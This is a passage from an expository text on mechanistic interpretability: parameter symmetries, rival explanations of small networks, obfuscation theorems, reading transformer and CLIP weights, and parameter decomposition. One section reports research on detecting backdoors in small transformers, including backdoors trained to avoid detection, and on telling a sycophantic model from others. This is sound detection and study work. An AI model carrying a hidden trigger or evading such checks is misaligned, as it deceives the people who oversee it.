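| Units swapped | 1 and 1, then 1 | 2 and −4, then 3 | 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 20 and −40, then 0.3 | 1 and 1, then 1 | 0.3 × 20 + 1 × 4 = 10 |

The three versions also give the same output as each other on every other input. Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. Rescaling multiplies a unit's total by ten, which doesn't change whether the total is negative, so the unit's result is always ten times as large. An output weight a tenth of the size cancels this out.

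The units in a network with four hidden units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. For the 512 units of the network that adds modulo 113, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits, and rescaling gives infinitely many more versions. Researchers call such changes symmetries. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace the swapping of units to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen and show that attention layers also have symmetries. An attention score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, one for each token, so doubling the weights behind one list and halving those behind the other leaves the score unchanged.

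Swapping works with any rule the units apply to their totals, as long as they all apply the same one. Rescaling, however, fails for S-shaped rules such as the sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. Many units also add a constant to their total. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), one has to rescale that constant along with the input weights.

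None of these changes affects the functional organization, since the parts and their roles stay the same. But they limit what anyone can infer from a single weight. A large input weight isn't evidence that a unit matters, because a small output weight may offset it. Two networks may also work identically even if their first units look nothing alike.

### Every explanation of a small network

Disagreements about what the parts of one network do are harder to resolve. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained networks on logic functions of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations.

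One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers searched it in two ways, both of which resemble how people study larger models:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every way of deleting units and connections, and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers by itself. They then labelled each unit in it with a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
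- **Algorithm first.** They started with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. To test whether a unit held "A or B", they copied its activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicts. They tried only two formulas. Both passed every test, in a total of 159 different placements.

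A second XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail, helps explain why the numbers are so large. One of its units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. Treating this unit as a logic gate requires deciding how much activity counts as a 1. With the boundary at 0.321 it is a NOR gate, and at −0.003 it is a NAND gate. The designers of a digital chip decide which voltages count as 1, but nobody made that decision for this network. It might be more accurate to say the unit tracks how many inputs are 1, but the search considered only logic gates.

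Some of the other explanations differ in little more than wording. Four of 56 possible formulas fitted this network. Two of them use the same units, but one has "A or B" where the other has "neither A nor B", which is the same information with 0 and 1 exchanged. The counts therefore overstate the number of real rivals. Some differences are real, however. For example, the tests are consistent with "A or B" being in either of two units.

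Méloux and colleagues then varied the conditions to see whether the number of explanations would fall to one:

- **Larger networks had more explanations.** As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.
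- **Learning several functions at once helped up to a point.** The number fell as the researchers trained a network on up to four functions, but not clearly after that.
- **Training to a much lower error helped slightly.** Fewer formulas fitted, but each one still had about as many placements.
- **Noisy training inputs had mixed effects.** The average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the average number of labelled circuits rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

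Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. The researchers also doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

The problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

### Why full access doesn't settle the question

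Anderson argued that one representation can produce the same behaviour as another, so observing the internals could in principle distinguish them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with loops and one that passes signals in a single direction. Their outputs match exactly at the moment they respond, so no number of tests of that response can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

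Méloux and colleagues had every weight and activation in their network and could change any unit they liked, but many explanations still fit the network because the tests were too easy to pass. This is the reverse of the problem in the crab's stomach, where many different circuits produced one rhythm.

Much of the trouble arises because researchers test each explanation only on the units it names. In the second XOR network, two explanations put "A or B" in different units. Copying activations into either unit changes the output, so each explanation leaves out a unit that affects the output. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it excludes. This would count against both explanations and favour one that describes what the two units do together.

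When several parts of a network are each enough to produce a behaviour, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends more targeted interventions over a preference for simple explanations. It adds that whether an explanation is unique depends on the question, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how one measures the fit.

In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons. Something similar can happen with neural networks. After researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers, a simple program could still partly predict from its activations whether film reviews were positive. If a method finds an explanation as often in random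 networks as in trained ones, finding one in a trained network has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence that the network learned what the explanation describes. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on a randomized copy of the network.

Evidence from trained language models is less discouraging. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families. More than one subset was often enough to produce the answer when the model had low confidence in it, but this was less common when confidence was high.

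He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer when a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. They tested each set by copying its activations from another sentence and checking whether the answer changed to match. In five models that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of heads out of 144 was enough, but in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, no pair was enough. So a narrow question about a real model can have a single answer, though that answer depends on how often the copying has to work. When the researchers required a 95% success rate, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

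### Testing whether two models share an explanation

It may be possible to tell that two models work in the same way without knowing what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every model, so they use an approximate test:

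1. Make a variant of model 1 by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. The variant should have the same explanation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear formula can translate the activations of model 1 into those of its variant, and into those of model 2.
3. Record whether model 1 is closer to its own variant than to model 2.
4. Do the same starting from model 2, and repeat many times.

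If the models share an explanation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and falls to 0 if the variant is always closer. For example, if the variant is closer in 150 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew because they had written them. The models checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Across 100 variants of each algorithm, models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The test therefore detected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

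Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on the name-completion task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Other researchers had already found that the Pythia models share one circuit and the GPT-2 models another, so this is a useful independent check. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

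If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But to make the variants for GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside the circuit, so mistakes in finding circuits would carry over into the test. The test could also miss differences between algorithms that use similar activations, as the clock and pizza algorithms partly do.

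### Rules of inference and levels of detail

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have become good at finding things inside networks but lack agreed rules for drawing conclusions from them. They propose that researchers should:

- treat the choice of what to study, such as single units or whole circuits, as a hypothesis
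- distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses
- distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does
- distinguish what each part does from how the parts depend on one another
- look for what stays the same across different networks, and reconsider the first choice if necessary

They add that every one of these steps depends on how the researchers took their measurements.

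An experiment on mice shows why the fourth rule matters. Before a mouse moves, an area on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. This suggests that each side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. If they had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

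These rules would prevent some common mistakes, but they set no standard for how strong the evidence must be and don't cover cases where two explanations satisfy all of them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose more concretely that papers should list the assumptions behind their causal claims and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false. They examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on this. A second check of 30 papers gave a similar result. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so that sample may not represent the field, but the practice does seem rare.

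One objection is that several explanations needn't conflict. A cash register adds prices, carries digits and switches transistors, and all three descriptions are true. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this objection and counted only explanations of the same behaviour in the same terms. Those explanations gave different intermediate steps or put the same step in different places. This answers the objection well for many of their cases, but not for the unit that could be either NAND or NOR, where the two labels are partial descriptions of one graded response.

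Two explanations are compatible if they never predict different results for the same intervention. If they do, researchers can carry out the intervention to see which prediction is right. Researchers can also check whether two circuits do the same job, but recent results differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs for one task led a search method to different circuits in Pythia models, but that these circuits were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) made the same measurement on its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Different circuits are therefore compatible explanations in some cases but not in others, and researchers have to check each case.

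Sun and Toneva reach a related conclusion, that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of detail. All models with the same behaviour share an explanation that consists only of inputs and outputs, while almost no two models share one that includes every weight.

### Programs that can't keep a secret

Computer scientists have studied a more extreme version of the problem, in which someone deliberately makes a program hard to understand. An obfuscator turns a program into another that computes the same function and isn't much longer or slower. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) asked whether the new program could reveal nothing beyond its behaviour.

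They defined this precisely. Let C be a program and O(C) its obfuscated version. For every efficient procedure A that reads code and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient procedure S that can only run C on inputs of its choice, and does almost as well:

|P(A(O(C)) = yes) − P(S using C = yes)| is negligible for every C

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. Computer scientists call this requirement virtual black-box obfuscation.

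Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet it for all programs. The main idea uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret message:

- The vault outputs the message if its input is the password, and 0 otherwise.
- The tester takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if the result is the message.

Anyone who has the code for both programs can run the tester on the vault's code and get a 1. The tester would output 0 if the vault were a fake that always outputs 0. This works however well someone has scrambled the code, because the scrambled vault must still give the same outputs as the original.

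A person who can only run the programs has no code to give to the tester, so they would have to guess the password to find out whether the vault is real. A 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Barak and colleagues completed the argument by combining the vault and the tester into one program.

For such programs, any feasible amount of testing gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between a real vault and a fake, while any working code settles the question immediately. This strongly supports looking inside. But one learns only about the program's behaviour, that some input produces the message, and not which parts the program has or how they work together. The proof also concerns specially designed functions, and doesn't show that every program has such a secret.

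### Code that hides where it came from

The same paper defined a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. Take two programs, C₀ and C₁, that have the same length and give the same output for every input. For every efficient test T that reads code and answers yes or no:

|P(T(O(C₀)) = yes) − P(T(O(C₁)) = yes)| is negligible

Nobody can feasibly tell which of the two programs an obfuscated version came from. This is consistent with the result about the vault, because a real vault and a fake one behave differently, and the weaker standard only requires hiding differences between programs that behave alike.

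A very slow obfuscator can meet the standard in principle. It goes through all programs of the given length in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the right function. It returns the same program for C₀ and C₁, so the output contains no trace of which one it started from. Doing this quickly is difficult. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) shows how to build an efficient obfuscator if certain well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. "Efficient" again has its technical sense, and the construction is far too slow for ordinary software.

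Suppose one program computes nested sums by finishing each bracket in turn, and another keeps a running total. If they have the same length and accept the same inputs, an obfuscator of this kind could hide which method the programmer used, even from someone with the complete code. Any computationally feasible test of the code would give a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two methods.

This limits what someone can learn about where code came from, which is a different question from how the code now works. The slow obfuscator, for example, discards the original program and returns one with its own organization. Someone might be able to work out that organization without learning what the original program was.

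Neither theorem shows that neural networks are unreadable, because training isn't designed to hide anything. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient method can recover the original algorithm from every program, but an efficient method could still work on most of the networks that training produces.

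## What the weights of a language model show without running it

Programmers sometimes have to work out what a program does from only its compiled form, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this task to studying a trained network. The weights are like the compiled program, the network's design is like the processor that runs it, and the activations are like the contents of memory during a run.

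Comparing weights to a program's code helps explain why researchers read them. Researchers could try every possible input to the network that adds modulo 113, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Its weights, like the code of an operating system, are a finite description of what it does with all of them. The comparison also explains why one weight means little by itself. To understand a weight, one must know what the activations on either side of it stand for, just as one must know what x and y stand for to understand the instruction y = x + 5.

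Comparing a network to a computer program is less helpful for finding the variables. Processors work on whole bytes, so most programs keep each variable in its own place in memory. In some networks, training similarly tends to use one unit for one property, because the rule that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately. But many units respond to several unrelated properties, which Olah calls a "really tricky problem". It is also harder to set aside parts of a network, because an ordinary network uses nearly all of its weights on every input, while a program skips much of its code on any given run.

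### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

In transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers, researchers can describe what the weights do in terms of tokens, which avoids the problem of finding variables. Each attention head has four matrices of weights. The query and key matrices turn each token's embedding into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The value matrix determines what information the head takes from each token, and the output matrix determines what the head does with that information.

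Suppose a model has read "keep it in" and has to predict the next word. To keep the sums short, each list in this invented head has only one number:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 3 | 0 | 0 |

1. The current token is "in", so its scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for "keep" and 0 for the other two.
2. The head turns the scores into proportions by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total. "Keep" gets 20.1 / 22.1 = 91%, and "it" and "in" get 4.5% each.
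3. The head collects 0.91 × 2 = 1.82.
4. If the output weight for "mind" is 1.5, the head adds 1.82 × 1.5 = 2.7 to that word's score. This makes "mind" about 15 times as probable, compared with any word whose score the head leaves alone.

The query and key weights of an attention head affect its output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other would change nothing. That product determines which tokens the head attends to, and the product of the value and output weights determines what it copies from them.

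Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that for a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, one can calculate both products for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary without running the model. One can even predict mistakes from the weights. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", it can help produce "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what it copies depends only on "keep", so it must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" after either word, which also makes "keep in bay" more likely. This mistake is good evidence of how the head works, because nobody would design a procedure that makes it.

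Later layers are harder to read this way because their inputs are mixtures of information from earlier tokens rather than plain embeddings, and the mixture depends on the text.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues also studied models with two attention layers, where they found heads that continue repeated sequences. They named these induction heads. If a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Byron" more probable as the next word. It needs help from a head in the first layer:

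1. The first-layer head looks from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of "Byron" now holds the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a position that holds this information, and finds "Byron".
3. It copies "Byron" and raises its score as the next word.

The researchers identified these heads from activations. They looked at where heads attended in real text, and they ran the models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can continue only by finding the earlier copy. They then used the weights to check the mechanism. Multiplying the matrices along the path through both heads gives a table of how strongly each token attends to a position that follows any given token, and the score should be highest when the two tokens are the same. The value and output matrices should make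 attending to a token raise that token's score as a prediction for the next token. Both tendencies were strong in the heads that had behaved like induction heads.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, some with billions of weights. Most of these models had feed-forward layers, which make the products of weight matrices harder to interpret, so the researchers identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The heads appeared during training at about the same time as the models became sharply better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Reading the weights therefore succeeded for induction heads in small models, where it confirmed a mechanism that activations had suggested.

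### More features than units

Units often respond to several unrelated properties because a network can represent more properties, or features, than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small networks. The simplest case has two units and three features. Each feature has its own combination of values on the two units: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. These directions are 120° apart. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's current value by the matching value in that feature's combination and adds the results.

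| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Replacing negative results with zero gives the right answer when only one feature is present, but when A and B are both present, each is recovered at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well if features rarely occur together, as is true of most things a text can be about.

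Superposition makes single weights hard to read because every weight attached to unit 1 affects all three features. Knowing the three directions helps only partly. A later unit that detects A has a link of −0.5 to B that exists only because the directions overlap, and someone reading the weights could mistake it for a rule that B is evidence against A. A language model has far more features, so it has far more of these accidental links.

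### Separating real connections from noise

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to find the links that matter. They used transcoders, which are larger substitutes for a model's feed-forward layers, trained so that only a few of their many units are active at a time. Each of these units usually responds to something more specific than an ordinary unit does, and the researchers treat each one as a feature. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one is then a product:

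effect = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the link between them

The weights fix only the strength of the link between two features, and the link's effect also depends on the earlier feature's activation. If the strength is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the effect is 2. If the earlier feature is inactive, the effect is zero, however strong the link.

The WeightLens method assumes that a link is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. In GPT-2, a token becomes a candidate for what a feature responds to if its link to that feature is at least four standard deviations from the average. For links from features in earlier layers, the threshold is three, and the earlier feature's own tokens become candidates. The method then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature.

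A strong link is weak evidence by itself, because a search through thousands of links will find some strong ones by chance. If the links were random and followed a normal distribution, about 1.6 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have links more than four standard deviations above the mean. In a layer with 16,000 features, about 22 would have links more than three standard deviations above it.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many of the strongest links matched the connections that were active on relevant prompts, but that some did not hold across contexts. WeightLens described features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context at least as well as methods based on activations did. For features that depend on context, the researchers used a second method that uses activations. Even WeightLens requires running the original model on a great deal of text to train a transcoder.

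### Labelling the weights of CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, came closer to using the weights alone. They studied CLIP, a model that gives pictures and text comparable embeddings, so that a photo of a dog is embedded near the word "dog". They multiplied the value and output matrices of each attention head in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, then used singular value decomposition to split each product into 64 parts. Each part has a direction the head reads from, a direction it writes to, and a strength.

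The labels for a writing direction are a few words or phrases whose CLIP embeddings add up to something close to it. One direction's labels included "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and another's included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A language model rated such sets of labels as coherent, but this is poor evidence that they are correct, because the labelling method is designed to favour words that are similar to one another.

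Changing the model provided a better test. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their usual habitats, which misleads a model that relies on the background. The researchers removed the directions whose labels concerned backgrounds:

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the directions labelled as background | 82.7% | 70.6% |
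| Remove the same number at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |

If the labels were meaningless, removing the labelled directions should have worked no better than removing random ones. However, a similar attempt to suppress violent and sexual content had little effect. For unsafe text queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe picture among the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

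The labels describe what a head can write, but not when it does so, because Gentile and colleagues did not analyse the query and key matrices. The method also depends on CLIP's text encoder, which supplies a ready-made dictionary for interpreting its image encoder. Most networks have no such dictionary for their middle layers.

### Training a language model to read weights

Another approach is to give a network's weights to a language model and ask it what the network does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights each. The language model received the transformers' weights as numbers, in place of words.

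Researchers first asked a language model to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. When the model had to compute a whole feed-forward layer in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The layer adds its result to its own input, and the input alone gave the right answer 45.1% of the time, so the model had learned to ignore most of the weights. The researchers then had it do only the multiplications, in five separate steps, while ordinary code did everything else. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. This shows that a language model can carry out a network's arithmetic if someone else arranges the steps, but not that it can identify what the network's parts do.

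The researchers also trained a reader to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Here, a trigger token made a transformer choose a fixed answer. They trained the reader on about 4,400 transformers, many with deliberate flaws such as inactive units or oversized attention weights, but none with a backdoor. The reader then answered 13 questions about each of 100 new transformers, half of which had a backdoor.

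Each score below is the chance that a transformer with a backdoor looks more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers wrote the formula, a simple one, to detect unusual value and output weights.

| Type of backdoor | Trained reader | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to avoid detection | 0.82 | 0.80 |
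| Trigger at the end, mostly bypassing attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Trigger at the start, with a much weaker effect | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The reader is more reliable than the formula when the type of backdoor is unknown. But in a test that used only the first type, it flagged 20% of clean transformers to catch 94% of those with backdoors, a likelihood ratio of 4.7. If one transformer in 100 had such a backdoor, a flagged transformer would have less than a 5% chance of having one.

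Kabra and colleagues conclude that the reader detects statistical signs of backdoors rather than the mechanism. When they started from the version that had learned to do a network's arithmetic, detection improved for the first type of backdoor, but the overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73. That starting point should have helped if detection depended on following the computation.

### Asking a general-purpose model

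Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, report giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network. With no tools and no special training for the task, Astra answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, a game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reviewed the group's eight experiments and noted that Astra identified the right game for all four game-playing networks it was given and the right shape for three networks that draw shapes.

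Identifying the games was easier than it sounds, because the prompt told Astra which inputs represented the player, the moving objects and so on, and the first layer's weights were arranged like the squares of the game's grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plotted the size of these weights with three lines of code. In the plot for Breakout, the player's weights form a horizontal line at the bottom. This line suggests where the player can be, and anyone who knows Breakout can recognize the game from it, but it reveals little about how the network chooses its moves.

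In one of two other experiments, both on language models, Astra had to say which of two models was sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with users whatever they say. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts. When the researchers let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by guessing one time in eight.

In the other, Astra looked for attention heads that copy tokens in three small models, and its answers exactly matched the copying heads found by measurement. This is the best evidence that it recovered part of a mechanism, because the researchers could check its answers against the heads' behavior. As Maier points out, Astra used the method that Elhage and colleagues had published. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that such abilities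 probably emerged because Astra's training included earlier experiments by people. Knowing what to look for also helped the engineers who read the 6502.

Astra also edited networks. One that controls a car had failed in all 256 attempts at a jump, but succeeded in all 1,024 attempts after Astra changed 3.5% of its weights without using tools. This is hard to explain by luck, but it was the only such edit, and Astra could have overridden the old behaviour without understanding much of it.

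The edit that received the most attention raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 7.9% to 48.1% on a mathematics test by stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra ran the model to work out what to change, so the edit did not come from reading the weights alone. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a known technique, pushing the activations in a fixed direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) did the same job with a standard optimization method and changed an eighth as many weights.

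### Controls for familiar answers

A language model that knows many public datasets might guess what a network does from its size and a few telltale numbers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools or class names.

Two of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photos in ten classes, and Claude identified the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It found a real pattern in the last layer's weights, which separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

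Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, putting the vehicles at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Claude found the new grouping but labelled the outputs as if they were in the standard order, and it got all nine pairs of classes it interpreted wrong. For example, it labelled the car and truck outputs as deer and horse. Someone who had followed the computation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed to know the order. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each layer instead, Claude's confidence fell to 45%, but it still guessed CIFAR-10 and didn't notice the shuffling.

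Less familiar data led to similar mistakes:

- Claude took networks trained on Japanese characters for ones trained on handwritten digits.
- It guessed CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photos of fast food.
- It described a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one for animal photos. Claude correctly linked a feature for dark green to one output, which it labelled "frog". The output was for trees.

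Claude was better at inferring how a network had been trained. It correctly worked out from one network's stored averages that training had stopped after about three updates. Claude's accounts suggest that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, although such accounts may not be accurate.

Ahmed ran most conditions only once and did not test Astra. It may also be impossible to follow 125,000 weights in one reply without a calculator, so Claude might do better if it could write code. But reordering the outputs is a useful control for any claim of this kind, because it leaves the mechanism unchanged and makes the familiar answer wrong. Statistical signs and prior knowledge explain most of the successes in these experiments better than a recovered mechanism does. To test more directly whether a reader can follow the computation, Ahmed proposes giving it a network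 and one specific input and asking for the exact outputs.

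## Networks split into parts or trained to have few connections

The weights of an ordinary network are hard to read partly because its units don't correspond to functions. Researchers have looked for better parts by grouping strongly connected units and by splitting the weights into simple pieces. They have also trained networks with so few connections that single units are easier to understand.

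### Clusters of units

A group at the University of California, Berkeley used connections to look for parts in neural networks, as others had done for the 6502 and the visual cortex. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes the experiments. The researchers took the size of a weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of the connection between two units. They looked for clusters of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest.

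Suppose units A and C are in one layer, and B and D are in the next. The connections A–B and C–D have strength 8, while A–D and C–B have strength 1. If we group A with B, the strengths of their connections add up to 9 + 9 = 18, of which 2, or 11%, lead outside the group. If we group A with D instead, 16 of the 18, or 89%, lead outside. The researchers used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that looks for a division into groups where the average share of connection strength leading outside is low.

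A few large weights can create clusters by chance, so the researchers compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In one experiment, they trained ten networks with dropout to recognize handwritten digits and removed 90% of the weights. When the algorithm divided these networks into ten clusters, an average of 67% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. Each network was more clustered than all 320 of its copies. The clusters are therefore real, but they are far from separate modules, since most of their connection strength leads outside them. With only two clusters, no network was significantly more clustered than its copies.

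Learning seems to produce clusters even when a network only memorizes random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels couldn't learn the labels, and were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Ten networks trained on only 3,000 such images, without dropout, all memorized the labels, and all were more clustered than their shuffled copies. So clusters are poor evidence that a network has learned a general procedure.

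The researchers also expected networks to be more clustered when trained on tasks that could be divided up. One task was to add two digits shown side by side, so that different units could read each digit. Networks trained on it were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw the same digit twice, but not in absolute terms. They also expected networks trained on a mixture of images of digits and vertical lines to be more clustered than networks trained on either kind alone, but their clustering fell between the two.

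Disabling a cluster generally reduced accuracy more than disabling a random group of units, and it was easier to find an input that strongly activated a whole cluster than one that strongly activated a random group. But some clusters were no more important than random groups, and the clusters didn't seem to specialize in particular classes of image. The method can identify units that probably work together, but not what they do.

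### Writing weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the units. It writes all of a network's weights as a sum of pieces, so one unit can take part in many pieces and one piece can involve many units. This suits networks with superposition, where a single unit carries several features. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three requirements:

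- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, which detects one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output. Each of its weights is the product of a number from the first pattern and a number from the second. The table shows an invented matrix that connects two inputs to two outputs, and two ways of writing it as a sum of rank-one pieces.

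| Connection | Whole matrix | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The whole matrix can be written as A + B or as C + D. A responds to the sum of the two inputs and B to their difference, while C responds only to input 1 and D only to input 2. If the inputs are 5 and 5, the outputs are 20 and 20. A produces these by itself because the difference is zero, but in the other split C and D are both necessary. If the inputs are 5 and 0, the outputs are 15 and 5. C produces these by itself because input 2 is zero, but A and B are both necessary.

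Both splits satisfy the first and last requirements equally well. Which one needs fewer pieces at a time depends on whether the network usually receives inputs like 5 and 5 or like 5 and 0. The weights don't contain that information, so every parameter decomposition method also runs the network and uses its activations to decide which pieces matter.

### From estimated importance to deliberate damage

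The earliest of these methods was attribution-based parameter decomposition. It used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change, to estimate how much each piece contributed to an output, and it kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues list three problems with this method. Each piece took up as much memory as the whole network, so 1,000 pieces would need 1,000 times the memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces each input should use. Gradients can also give poor estimates of how much a piece contributes.

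Their stochastic method uses rank-one pieces within single matrices, which take much less memory, and replaces the estimates with a test:

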